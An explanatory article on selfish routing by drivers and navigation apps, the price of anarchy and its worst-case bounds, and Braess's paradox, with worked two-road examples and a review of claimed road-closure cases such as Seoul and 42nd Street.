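# Selfish routing by navigation apps and autonomous fleets, and the price of anarchy

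## What does it mean for a driver or an app to route selfishly?

Selfish routing means choosing the route that gets the traveller to the destination fastest, without considering the delay the trip causes other people. Most drivers do roughly this, and navigation apps do it for them. Routes that are best for each driver separately can leave drivers as a group spending more time on the road than they need to. The price of anarchy measures this loss as the total travel time when everyone routes selfishly, divided by the lowest total possible for the same trips. A value of 1 means that selfish routing adds no travel time, and a value of 1.1 means that it makes the total 10% longer than the best possible.

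Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist, described selfish routing in 1920 using an example of two roads and some carts. *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (Wardrop, 1952), a paper for a meeting of British civil engineers, gave the idea the form that traffic engineers still use. Navigation apps have since allowed a single piece of software to pick routes on a larger scale. People were driving more than 1 billion kilometres a day with Google Maps when *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) explained how the app works.

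### Roads and their travel-time functions

Traffic models represent a road network as a set of links, each a stretch of road between two junctions. A trip has an origin and a destination, and a route is a chain of links that joins them. Real networks can be large. *Network Models of Route Choice*, an article from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, mentions practical cases with over 10,000 junctions and links, a million pairs of origin and destination, and a billion routes in use.

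What makes routing interesting is that the time to drive a link depends on how many others are driving it. A travel-time function is a formula for that dependence. The best-known one comes from the US Bureau of Public Roads, which printed it in its *Traffic assignment manual for application with a large high speed computer* (1964), a guide to predicting traffic on planned roads with the IBM mainframes of the day:

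T = T₀ × [1 + 0.15 × (V / C)⁴]

Here T₀ is the time to drive the link when it is empty, V is the volume of traffic on it, and C is its "practical capacity", a planning figure that traffic can exceed, but at lower speeds. The manual gives the example of a link one mile long with a practical capacity of 32,000 vehicles a day. The link takes 1.31 minutes to drive when empty, at about 46 miles an hour. With 50,000 vehicles a day, V / C is 1.56, the bracket comes to 1.89, and the drive takes 2.48 minutes, at 24 miles an hour.

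Because of the fourth power, an extra car adds far more delay on a busy road than on a quiet one. At half of practical capacity, traffic adds less than 1% to the empty-road time; at capacity it adds 15%, and at twice capacity 240%. The formula is a simplification because it treats each link as unaffected by the links around it. Wardrop had already pointed out that on heavily intersected roads, the behaviour of one section can depend on its neighbours so much that the section has no definable capacity of its own.

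### Wardrop's two principles

Wardrop considered two possible rules for how traffic divides among the available routes, given the travel-time functions and the trips people want to make.

Under Wardrop's first rule, all the routes that drivers use between two places take the same time, and any unused route would take longer. The result is a user equilibrium, which many authors call a Wardrop equilibrium: a traffic pattern in which no driver can shorten the trip by changing route while the others keep to theirs. If one route were quicker than another, some drivers would switch to it, slowing the quick route and relieving the slow one until the times matched. Wardrop thought this rule "quite a likely one in practice".

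Under his second rule, trips are assigned to routes so that the average journey time is as low as possible. With a fixed number of trips, this also minimises the total travel time of all drivers, and the assignment is called the system optimum. Travel times on different routes need not be equal, so some drivers may have to take a slower route than another they can see on the map.

The two patterns can be similar. Wardrop calculated both for a hypothetical case with three routes and wrote that the advantage of the second over the first was "not very great". The patterns are the same when the roads are so empty that one more car slows nobody.

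User equilibrium is an idealisation. It assumes that all travellers choose by the same criterion, as IMA's article notes, and Wardrop himself conceded that comfort and the state of the road also influence drivers. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (2025) treats the equilibrium as a first approximation of reality and only one of several plausible selfish rules. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) describes another, in which drivers accept any route whose cost is within some tolerance of the lowest. User equilibrium probably fits best where people repeat the same trip under similar conditions. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, suggest daily rush-hour commuters as the natural case on roads.

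The equilibrium is still a useful benchmark. If travel times vary smoothly with traffic and never fall as traffic grows, an equilibrium always exists, and if a network has several, they all have the same total travel time. The network's price of anarchy therefore doesn't depend on which equilibrium the traffic reaches. Roughgarden and Tardos credit the result about equilibria to work by Martin Beckmann and colleagues in the 1950s.

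### Pigou's two roads

The standard illustration uses two roads, and Pigou's original version had no numbers. He observed that drivers left to themselves would spread over the two roads until both were equally troublesome, and that moving a few carts off the worse road might greatly help those still on it while barely slowing the other. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, shows that Pigou meant the roads as an example for a claim about industries with diminishing returns, rather than as a study of traffic. The claim was wrong, as the economist Frank Knight helped to show in 1924, and Pigou dropped the example from later editions of his book. Transport economists took it up again in the 1950s to study traffic, which most readers now assume was Pigou's purpose.

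In the modern version, 1,000 drivers travel from the same suburb to the same station. One road is long and wide and always takes 1 hour. The other is short and narrow, and takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it takes 15 minutes if a quarter of them use it, 30 minutes if half do, and an hour if they all do.

The narrow road never takes more than an hour, and it takes less than an hour whenever anyone is on the wide road. So every driver has a reason to take the narrow road, all 1,000 do, and each trip takes 60 minutes. This is the user equilibrium, because no driver can save time by switching to the wide road.

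Now suppose that somebody could assign the routes. With a share x on the narrow road, the average trip in hours is

x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = x² − x + 1

which is lowest at x = ½. Half the drivers then take 60 minutes on the wide road and half take 30 minutes on the narrow one, for an average of 45. The price of anarchy is 60 / 45, or 4/3. (Roughgarden and Tardos proved that no network can do worse than this if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic.)

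Compared with the equilibrium, the even split gets 500 people to the station half an hour sooner and makes nobody later. But it would not last if drivers were free to choose. Any one of the 500 on the wide road could save almost 30 minutes by switching to the narrow one, so drivers would keep switching until the narrow road again took an hour.

### The delay that a driver does not feel

The gap arises from the delay each driver causes other people. When one more driver joins the narrow road, the trip there gets longer by a thousandth of an hour, or 3.6 seconds, for everyone already on it. With nearly all of the 1,000 drivers there, those seconds add up to about an hour of other people's time. The total extra delay that one more vehicle imposes on everyone else using the road is called the congestion externality.

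The general formula takes one line of calculus. If f vehicles use a road and each takes a time t(f), their total time is f × t(f). Adding a vehicle raises that total at the rate

t(f) + f × t′(f)

where t′(f) is the slope of the travel-time function. The first term is the new driver's own travel time. The second, the flow times the slope, is the congestion externality. A selfish driver compares roads by the first term alone, and the system optimum depends on the sum.

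On Pigou's narrow road the numbers, in minutes, run as follows.

| Share of drivers on the narrow road | Driver's own time there | Delay added for others | Sum | Average trip over both roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | 15 | 30 | 48.75 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| 75% | 45 | 45 | 90 | 48.75 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 |

On the wide road the sum is always 60, because a driver there spends an hour and delays nobody. Moving another driver onto the narrow road lowers the total while that road's sum is below 60 and raises it when the sum is above 60. The two sums are equal when drivers split evenly between the roads, which is the optimum. Drivers who consider only their own time keep moving to the narrow road until the second column of the table reaches 60.

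Wardrop's second rule leads to the same condition, which is that the sum of the two terms must be equal on all routes in use. Roughgarden and Tardos restate this in a form that later work on tolls and route guidance relies on. If each road's travel time is replaced with the sum and everyone chooses selfishly by the new figures, the resulting equilibrium is the system optimum, under mild conditions on the travel-time functions. Selfish routing can therefore raise total travel time only because drivers leave out one of the terms when they compare routes.

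That term can be large on ordinary roads. In the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the flow times the slope equals four times each driver's delay relative to an empty road. On the manual's one-mile link with 50,000 vehicles a day, each driver loses 1.17 minutes to congestion, so one more vehicle adds about 4.7 minutes to the others' combined travel time, while its own driver spends 2.5 minutes on the link. Spread over 50,000 vehicles, the added time is less than six thousandths of a second each, which is too little for any driver to notice.

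### How a navigation app picks a route

To recommend a route, an app needs an estimate of how long each link will take and a way to search for the best chain of links.

Navigation apps estimate the current speed of traffic by pooling location data from phones on the road. On a long trip, the driver may not reach a given link for another 20 or 50 minutes, and its traffic may have changed by then. Lau describes how Google Maps therefore combines live data with each road's history. Traffic on the 280 freeway in Northern California, for example, typically moves at 65 miles an hour between 6 and 7 in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. According to Google's documentation for its road-data service, live data dominate for nearby segments, with historical patterns counting for more further along the route. Google Maps uses machine learning to combine the two. *ETA Prediction with Graph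 Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that works on a map of connected road segments. Once in service, it cut the number of poor arrival-time estimates by more than 40% in cities such as Sydney. Waze, another widely used app, predicts arrival times by a similar method, according to BGR's *How Does Google Maps Predict Traffic?*.

Once every link has a travel time, finding the fastest route is a shortest-path problem, for which mathematicians published efficient methods in the 1950s. The *Traffic assignment manual for application with a large high speed computer* describes how highway planners borrowed the idea from work on telephone networks, where companies had to route long-distance calls that customers dialled directly. Current methods are far faster. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues,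 2025) surveys one family of methods, which prepares shortcuts through the road map in advance and then refreshes their travel times as conditions change, so that each search examines only a small part of the network.

Google Maps scores routes on road surface, the size and directness of roads, and closures as well as time, and it scores them again during the trip if conditions change. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a Google model with 360 million parameters that infers from people's driving how they weigh time against tolls, road conditions and personal preferences. All of these factors concern the user's own trip. In the terms of the previous section, the app gives each link its t(f), perhaps with extra terms for the user's comfort or money, and leaves out f × t′(f). Two Google engineers, Arora and Kreidieh, wrote in *The power of collaboration* (July 2026) that routing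 for the individual vehicle is standard across the leading navigation products, while routing for the whole system is "not yet present".

Such an app pushes traffic towards the user equilibrium because it supplies what Wardrop's first rule takes for granted. A driver without an app may use the same road for years without learning that a parallel one is five minutes quicker. An app with good estimates finds the quicker road at once and recommends it to every user whose trip it suits, until the added traffic has used up the advantage. It makes no difference that software does the choosing: as Roughgarden and Tardos note, the same equilibrium arises when a shortest-path computation assigns the routes, provided that it measures length in travel time. (Where tolls and preferences enter the score, the thing that evens out is this wider cost, and minutes alone may still differ between routes.)

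Traffic that is pushed towards equilibrium may not reach it. Many drivers use no app, and an app that reacts to conditions a few minutes old can send too many cars to the same alternative. The planners of 1964 had a similar problem with their computer program, which put every trip on its fastest route, recalculated the travel times, and repeated the cycle. If the program adopted the new times in full, traffic on some links swung back and forth from one round to the next, so the planners moved only a quarter of the way to the new times in each round. Equilibrium isn't always good for drivers, either. Under some conditions, a new road makes everyone's equilibrium trip longer, an effect called Braess's paradox.

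"Selfish" here describes an objective. Roughgarden and Tardos assume users who are "purely selfish (but not malicious)", meaning that they take the quickest route available. A surgeon driving to an emergency and a teenager driving to the beach are both selfish in this sense if they do so. An app's designers choose its objective, and they could give the same route search different weights for the roads. Even a considerate driver, willing to give up five minutes for others, would usually not know which of two routes to take, because the answer depends on the traffic and the travel-time function of every link on both. On Pigou's narrow road, each driver adds an hour in total to the others' travel time, but no more than 3.6 seconds to any one driver's trip.

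## How much can selfish routing cost in the worst case?

Pigou's two roads have a price of anarchy of 4/3. One might expect much larger losses in a real network, with thousands of links and drivers whose routes cross on the way to different destinations.

Interest in the worst case came from computer science. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a paper first presented in 1999, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) asked how much performance the internet loses because its users act without coordination. They studied Nash equilibria, in which no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. A user equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among drivers. Earlier researchers had mostly compared a system's best equilibrium with its optimum, because they hoped to steer the system to that equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted to know how much harm a lack of coordination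 could do, so they divided the cost of the worst equilibrium by the optimal cost. They called the result the "coordination ratio". The name "price of anarchy" came in 2001.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's own results concern users sending data over shared links. Suppose two users each send one unit of data over one of two identical links, which they pick at random. Half the time they pick the same link, which then carries two units. The busier link carries 1.5 units on average, compared with 1 if the users had coordinated, so the ratio is 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that the ratio on two identical links is never higher, however many users there are. On roads, there are many drivers, each a tiny share of the traffic, and the natural measure is their total travel time rather than the load on the busiest link. Roughgarden and Tardos studied that version of the problem.

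### The 4/3 theorem

If travel time on every road is a straight-line function of traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 for any road layout, any origins and destinations, and any number of trips. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) gives a proof of only a few lines.

Suppose each road's travel time is t(x) = qx + r, where x is the traffic on the road, r is the time to drive it when empty, and q is the slope. Neither q nor r is negative. Let f be the road's traffic at the user equilibrium, and x its traffic under some other assignment of the same trips.

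Start by freezing every road's travel time at its equilibrium value, t(f). At those times, every driver is already on a fastest route, so no reassignment can lower the total. Summing over all roads,

Σ f × t(f) ≤ Σ x × t(f)

The left side is the total travel time at equilibrium, and the right side is what the total would be under the other assignment if each road's travel time stayed at its equilibrium value.

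Of course, they wouldn't. A road that loses traffic speeds up, so the frozen time overstates the true cost of using it. The overstatement on one road is

x × t(f) − x × t(x) = q × x × (f − x)

For a given f, the product x × (f − x) is largest when x is half of f, and it then equals f²/4. The overstatement is therefore at most qf²/4. This is no more than a quarter of the road's equilibrium cost, f × t(f), which equals qf² + rf. (On a road that gains traffic, the frozen time understates the cost, so the limit holds there too.) Adding up all the roads gives

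equilibrium total ≤ total under the other assignment + ¼ × equilibrium total

So the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 times the total under any other assignment, including the system optimum.

Pigou's roads exactly reach the limit this argument sets. Both roads take 60 minutes at equilibrium, so an even split would average 60 minutes if those times stayed frozen. It actually averages 45 minutes, and the 15-minute difference is a quarter of 60. Most networks stay below the limit, because a road contributes a full quarter only if all of its travel time comes from congestion and it carries exactly twice its optimal traffic. If congestion accounts for at most half of the equilibrium travel time on every road, the same steps limit the price of anarchy to 8/7, or about 1.14.

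Roughgarden and Tardos point out that the loss disappears if r is zero on every road. The total delay each driver causes others on a road then equals the driver's own travel time on it. Adding that delay to the driver's travel time doubles the total for every route, so the routes stay in the same order. Selfish routing does harm where some roads are much more sensitive to traffic than others.

Roughgarden and Tardos originally proved the theorem by halving the equilibrium traffic on every road. When travel time on each road is a straight-line function of its traffic, the halved pattern is the system optimum for half as many trips, and its total travel time is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. Adding back the other half of the trips raises the total by at least half of the equilibrium total, however a planner routes the traffic. The optimum for all the trips therefore has at least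 three-quarters of the equilibrium's total travel time.

### Steeper travel-time functions

Steeper functions, such as the fourth-power formula of the Bureau of Public Roads, allow larger losses.

Suppose Pigou's narrow road takes x⁴ hours instead of x. Everyone still uses it at equilibrium, and the trip still takes 60 minutes. But moving a third of the drivers to the wide road cuts the time on the narrow road to 12 minutes, and the average trip falls to 27.9 minutes. The price of anarchy is 60 / 27.9, or about 2.15.

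Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, proved that no network does worse if its travel-time functions are polynomials of degree 4 or less without negative coefficients, which covers the Bureau's formula. For polynomials of degree d, the highest possible price of anarchy is

1 / (1 − d × (d + 1)^(−(d + 1)/d))

This gives 1.33 for degree 1, 1.63 for degree 2, 1.90 for degree 3 and 2.15 for degree 4. The ratio grows without limit as the degree d increases, roughly in proportion to d / ln d.

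The shape of the network doesn't appear in the formula, and the short proof of the 4/3 theorem helps to explain why. The first step, freezing the travel times, works for any functions and any layout. The second step bounds how much the frozen time can overstate the total travel time on each road, as a share of that road's total at equilibrium. The overstatement is at most 25% for straight lines and about 53.5% for polynomials of degree 4, and this limit depends only on the road's function. Two parallel roads, one with a constant travel time, are enough to reach it. Knowing that a city has a grid or a ring road therefore doesn't improve the guarantee, although the city's actual price of anarchy does depend on its layout and its trips.

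Ordinary traffic can't reach 2.15 under the Bureau's formula, because each travel time includes the time it takes to drive the road when it's empty. The same road-by-road argument, applied to the formula, gives tighter limits for networks where traffic on every road stays below a given multiple of its practical capacity.

| Traffic on the busiest road at equilibrium, relative to practical capacity | Highest possible price of anarchy |
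|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 1.08 |
| 1.5 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 2.15 |

Networks reach even these figures only under conditions like Pigou's, where an uncongested alternative takes exactly as long as the congested road. A network with one badly overloaded road and many quiet ones will usually have a much lower price of anarchy than its row in the table gives.

Delay functions that rise steeply near a fixed capacity are worse than any polynomial. One example is the standard queueing formula 1 / (u − x), where u is a link's capacity and x is its traffic. Roughgarden showed that the worst price of anarchy under this formula depends on how close the total traffic is to the capacity of the smallest link. The worst case is about 2.1 when total traffic is at 90% of that capacity and 5.5 at 99%.

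### Selfish traffic and twice as many drivers

If travel times can rise arbitrarily steeply with traffic, selfish routing can be arbitrarily worse than optimal routing. Suppose Pigou's narrow road takes x¹⁰⁰⁰ hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The trip takes an hour if everyone uses that road but almost no time if 99% do, so moving 1% of the drivers to the other road would save nearly all of the total travel time.

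Roughgarden and Tardos found that, even in this case, total travel time at the user equilibrium is no more than the lowest possible total for twice as many drivers between each origin and destination. This requires only that travel time on each road vary continuously with traffic and never fall as traffic grows.

The proof raises each road's travel-time function wherever necessary so that the road never takes less than its equilibrium time. Every trip then takes at least as long as it did at equilibrium, whichever route the driver chooses, so twice as many trips take at least twice the equilibrium total. For any assignment of trips to routes, raising the functions adds at most one equilibrium total to the total travel time. This is because a road that carries f vehicles at equilibrium, each taking t(f) hours, gains at most t(f) hours for each of at most f vehicles. With the original functions,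 the doubled traffic therefore still takes at least one equilibrium total.

The result compares total travel times, and there are twice as many optimally routed drivers, so their average trip could be half as long as the selfish drivers'. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the comparison uses less extra traffic. If the optimally routed group has 50% more drivers, the selfish total is at most twice the optimal total, and if it has 10% more, the selfish total is at most ten times as large. Few planners would find a comparison with double the traffic reassuring, but the result is useful because it holds on any network, including those where the price of anarchy is very large.

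### Light, heavy and middling traffic

A network's price of anarchy depends on how many people are driving. Pigou's roads show the typical pattern. In this example, the wide road always takes 60 minutes, while the narrow road's travel time is proportional to the number of drivers on it and reaches 60 minutes at 1,000 drivers.

| Drivers | Average trip at user equilibrium (minutes) | Average trip at system optimum (minutes) | Price of anarchy |
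|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 750 | 45 | 40 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 45 | 1.33 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 52.5 | 1.14 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 57 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 58.5 | 1.03 |

With 500 drivers or fewer, the best routing puts everyone on the narrow road, so selfish routing does no harm. Beyond 1,000, each additional driver takes the wide road under both selfish and best routing. The best routing then saves a total of 250 hours of driving however many people travel, so the saving is a smaller share of total driving time as traffic grows.

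Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2018), in *When is selfish routing bad?*, proved that the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic for a large class of functions that includes all polynomials. In light traffic, drivers barely slow each other, so ignoring the delay they cause others does little harm. In very heavy traffic, the fourth-power term in the Bureau's formula becomes much larger than the time to drive the empty road, and the delay that a driver causes others comes close to four times the driver's own travel time on every road. The driver's quickest route is then also the best one for everybody. Traffic is still terrible in that case, and rerouting can't do much about it.

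The worst case also partly reflects the formulas used to model travel time. Correa and colleagues cite earlier traffic researchers who objected that these formulas let a road carry any volume of traffic and predict travel times for overloaded roads that have no real meaning.

Between the extremes, the price of anarchy can rise and fall several times. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2019) studies networks with a single origin and destination. As traffic grows, the set of fastest routes changes at certain levels of demand. With straight-line functions, the number of these levels is finite but can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Between two neighbouring levels, the price of anarchy either rises, falls, or dips once and recovers, so it must be highest at a level where the routes change. On Pigou's roads, it is highest at 1,000 drivers, when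 the wide road first becomes as quick as the narrow one.

Real cities have many origins and destinations, and demand between them grows at different rates. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Wang, Shao and Wu, 2026) extends the analysis to this case. It divides the possible combinations of demand into regions within which drivers use the same routes. With straight-line functions, the highest price of anarchy in a region always occurs on its boundary. And if all demands grow in proportion, the equilibrium changes routes at exactly twice the demand at which the optimum does. In Pigou's example, the optimum starts to use the wide road at 500 drivers, and selfish drivers start to use it at 1,000.

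Wang and colleagues illustrated their results on Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 24 junctions, 76 links and 528 pairs of origin and destination. When they used straight-line functions and scaled all the demands together, the equilibrium routes changed at 247 demand levels. With the Bureau's formula, they then raised only the demand from junction 10 to junction 16. The trend in the price of anarchy changed abruptly at about 6,420 trips, when drivers going from junction 4 to junction 16 stopped using one of their routes, and again at about 6,650, when drivers going from junction 10 to junction 7 started using a new one. Drivers going from junction 10 to junction 16 stayed on the same direct road throughout.

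The price of anarchy at one level of traffic is therefore a poor guide to its value at another. The variation can be small, though. In one region of the Sioux Falls network that Wang and colleagues mapped, the price of anarchy peaked at only 1.003.

### Drivers who accept a slightly slower route

Few drivers know travel times to the second, and many will keep to a familiar road even if it takes a minute longer. Cheng and Jiang (2026) showed in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* that even when everyone's route is within 1% of the fastest, total travel time can differ from its equilibrium value by much more than 1%.

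Their example joins ten copies of Pigou's network end to end. At equilibrium, every driver takes all ten narrow roads, and the trip takes 10 hours. If the drivers instead split into ten equal groups, and each group takes the wide road at a different stage and the narrow road at the other nine, every narrow road carries 90% of the drivers and takes 0.9 hours. Each trip then takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. A driver who switched to the narrow road at every stage would take 9.0 hours, so each driver's route is about 1% slower than the fastest available, but it still takes 9% less time than at equilibrium.

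If drivers accept routes up to a fraction ε slower than the fastest, and the travel-time functions are polynomials of degree d, total travel time can differ from its equilibrium value by a fraction of about √(dε) in either direction when ε is small. Because of the square root, a small tolerance can change the total by a much larger percentage. With a tolerance of 1%, the exact bounds are 9% lower and 11% higher for straight-line functions, and 17% lower and 24% higher for functions of degree 4.

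These are again extremes, and unlike the price of anarchy, they depend on the network's layout. Some networks with one origin and one destination consist only of roads and smaller networks joined end to end or side by side. On these, a tolerance of 1% can raise the total by at most 1% and can lower it by roughly 1% for each road on the longest route. Cross-links between parallel routes allow the larger swings even if no route has more than three roads.

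Drivers who tolerate a small detour give a route planner more room to improve traffic than one would expect, but the same tolerance can make traffic worse if nobody coordinates the detours. It also complicates measurement, because total travel time may be far from its equilibrium value even when each driver looks almost perfectly selfish.

### What the static model leaves out

All of these theorems assume a steady flow of traffic, a fixed number of trips, and so many drivers that each one has a negligible effect on traffic. They also assume that the travel time on each road depends only on that road's traffic. Some of these assumptions matter much more than others.

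The assumption that each driver is negligibly small is the least worrying. Roughgarden and Tardos constructed a network on which two large users, each sending all their traffic along one route, can reach an equilibrium arbitrarily worse than the optimum. The example only works because one user can change a road's travel time enormously. If adding one driver lengthens the time on any road by at most 1%, the guarantee that selfish routing takes no more total travel time than optimally routing twice the traffic weakens by only about 2%. A single car on a busy road has far less effect than that.

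The model also treats drivers as identical, although a loaded lorry slows others more than a small car. It holds the number of trips fixed too. If better routing made driving quicker, some people would drive more often or further, which would use up part of the time saved. Those extra trips would be worth something to the people making them, so total travel time alone would no longer measure the benefit.

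Interactions between roads are harder to handle mathematically. For example, drivers turning across oncoming traffic at a junction wait longer when the opposite road is busy. The first step of the proof still works, because at frozen travel times nobody can do better than a fastest route. But the second step compares a road's frozen travel time with its time under different traffic on that road. If the travel time also depends on traffic elsewhere, the difference is no longer limited to a quarter of the total time drivers spend on the road.

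Hard capacity limits can also raise the price of anarchy. Correa and colleagues gave each road a maximum flow and allowed drivers to switch only to routes with room to spare. The same trips can then have several equilibria with different total travel times. In one of their examples, two narrow roads each have room for half of the drivers. If half the drivers take a route that uses both narrow roads, they fill both, and everyone else has to take a long detour. In the optimum, each driver uses just one narrow road, and nobody needs the detour. The price of anarchy grows without limit as the detour gets longer, even with straight-line functions. The 4/3 bound holds only for the best equilibrium, and nothing in the model ensures that drivers will reach it.

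The assumption of steady flow is probably the least realistic for rush hour. A travel-time function gives the same delay for the same flow, however long the flow has lasted, but delay at a real bottleneck depends on the queue that has built up. If a road can discharge 2,000 vehicles an hour and 2,400 arrive in the first hour, 400 vehicles are waiting at the end of that hour, and a new arrival waits 12 minutes. After another hour of the same flow, the wait would be 24 minutes.

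When there is a queue, drivers who wait equally long can also cause very different delays for others. Suppose that arrivals fall to 1,600 an hour after the first hour, so that the queue clears at the end of the second. An extra vehicle at the start barely waits, but it delays each of the 4,000 vehicles behind it by 1.8 seconds, or 2 hours in total. An extra vehicle that arrives just before the queue clears also barely waits, but it delays almost nobody. In the Bureau's formula, by contrast, the externality is always four times the driver's own congestion delay. Drivers in a queueing model can also impose less delay by leaving home at a different time, which they can't do in a static model.

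Finally, a queue takes up space. At about 7.5 metres per vehicle, 400 waiting cars fill 3 kilometres of a single lane. If the nearest junction upstream is closer than that, the queue extends through it and blocks other roads, which traffic engineers call spillback. Rerouting a few cars before the queue reaches the junction could save far more time than you would calculate from a travel-time function for the bottleneck, because spillback also delays drivers who would turn off before the bottleneck.

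## Can a new road or better information slow everyone down?

A new road can make every driver's trip longer, even though it gives drivers more routes to choose from and the number of drivers stays the same. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published an example of this in 1968, and the effect is known as Braess's paradox. Telling drivers about existing roads can have the same effect.

### Braess's network

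In a common version of the example, 4,000 cars travel from Start to End each morning, by way of either A or B.

| Link | Travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Start to A | cars / 100 |
| A to End | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
| B to End | cars / 100 |

The two routes are symmetrical, so drivers split evenly between them. With 2,000 cars on each route, each link that slows down with traffic takes 20 minutes, and every trip takes 65 minutes.

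Now the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes almost no time. A driver at A can spend 45 minutes on the old road to End or cross to B and finish in 20. The shortcut stays the better choice however many people use it, because the link from B to End takes only 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it. For the same reason, drivers at Start prefer to reach B through A. At the user equilibrium everyone drives Start–A–B–End, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Going back to an old route doesn't help, because it now takes 85 minutes.

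A planner who could assign the routes would still use the shortcut, but sparingly. Suppose that z cars take it and the rest split evenly between the old routes. Each of the links that slow down then carries y = 2,000 + z/2 cars, each 45-minute link carries 4,000 − y, and the total travel time in minutes is

y² / 50 + 90 × (4,000 − y)

This is lowest at y = 2,250, when 500 cars take the shortcut. Those 500 trips take 45 minutes each and the other 3,500 take 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. So the new road could have made the average trip slightly shorter than the original 65 minutes, but trips take 80 minutes because of the routes drivers choose.

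The congestion externality explains why the best number of cars on the shortcut is 500. Starting from the even split, a driver who leaves the road from A to End for the shortcut saves 25 minutes. The switch also adds a hundredth of a minute to each trip of the 2,000 people driving from B to End, or 20 minutes in total, so the first few switches save more time than they add. Once 500 cars use the shortcut, the time saved and the time added are both 22.5 minutes, and each further switch delays other people by more than it saves the driver. Drivers keep switching because even the last one saves 5 minutes.

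Whether the shortcut helps depends on how many people are driving.

| Cars | Trip without shortcut (minutes) | Trip with shortcut (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 |
| 4,500 | 67.5 | 90 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 |

Below 3,000 cars, the shortcut makes everyone faster, and above 9,000 nobody uses it. A road like this could slow traffic at rush hour but speed it up at noon. The harm is greatest at 4,500 cars, when the shortcut makes trips a third longer. No new road can do worse than this if travel times rise linearly with traffic, because the 4/3 theorem compares the equilibrium with every other assignment of cars to routes, including one that leaves the new road empty.

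### How common is the paradox?

Whether the paradox can occur depends on the network's layout. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) recount a theorem by Igal Milchtaich about networks with one origin and one destination. The paradox can't occur on a series-parallel network, which is built only by joining parts end to end or side by side. On any other network of this kind, it occurs for some choice of travel-time functions. Braess's shortcut is a cross-link of the kind that series-parallel networks lack, and city streets have many such links.

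That theorem shows where the paradox is possible, but not that it happens often. In 1983 Steinberg and Zangwill derived conditions under which a new route makes trips longer, and concluded that, under their assumptions, a randomly added route is about as likely to cause the paradox as not. Engineers don't add routes at random, though, and they may or may not avoid the worst candidates.

Other researchers have searched models of real cities for roads that drivers would be better off without. Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* describes a study of Boston by Michael Gastner and colleagues, who found six possible closures that would reduce delay, including parts of Charles and Main streets. They found similar roads in New York and London. *New study finds that road closures can alleviate congestion* (Edelman, 2019) reports a similar result for selected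 streets in downtown Winnipeg. These results are predictions that depend on the travel-time functions and trips the modellers assumed. As the table above shows, whether a road is harmful or useful can depend on the number of cars.

### Seoul, Stuttgart and 42nd Street

Popular accounts usually support Braess's paradox with three cases in which a city closed a road and traffic reportedly improved. These cases would demonstrate the paradox only if the same number of drivers made the same trips in less time, but closures also change how many people drive. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the city's other bridges carried more cars, but the total number of cars crossing the river fell. New roads can attract drivers who fill the extra space, an effect economists call induced demand. This can leave a city no less congested after it builds a road, even when Braess's paradox doesn't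 occur.

The best-documented case is Seoul, which began demolishing the Cheonggye elevated highway in 2003 to restore the stream beneath it. The highway and its bypass had carried an average of 168,000 vehicles each weekday, according to Flores Dewey (2016), in *Seoul*. Chung, Hwang and Bae (2012), in *The loss of road capacity and self-compliance*, monitored traffic over several years and found that speeds fell immediately after the works, although many retellings say that traffic sped up. Subway ridership rose at the same time, and people made fewer trips by road. The city's account, Seoul Solution's *Removal of Overpasses in Seoul to Improve the Cityscape & Transportation Environment*, claims only that congestion was less severe than expected.

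Seoul also overhauled its bus system, partly to make up for the lost highway. The city redrew the routes, gave buses priority lanes and combined bus and subway fares. Flores Dewey reports that bus and subway ridership rose by 12.8% between 2003 and 2010. Because so many people changed how they travelled, researchers can't use the traffic data to isolate the effect of drivers choosing different routes.

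The use of Seoul as an example of Braess's paradox seems to go back to an earlier closure. In Streetsblog NYC's *Seoul's New Heart* (2006), a planner named Hwang recalls that car volumes dropped after the city shut one of three tunnels in 1999, and that he and his colleagues saw this as a case of the paradox. But a drop in car volumes is what one would expect if some people stopped driving, while Braess's paradox concerns travel times when the number of drivers stays the same.

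New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in April 1990. *Braess's Paradox* (McKelvey, 1992) describes the news as a feared traffic jam that never developed, while Science Norway's *Closing a road can reduce traffic* reports that traffic flowed better than usual. Earth Day fell on a Sunday that year, so most commuters were at home, and fear of a jam may have persuaded other people not to drive. Drivers also had only one day to settle into a new equilibrium.

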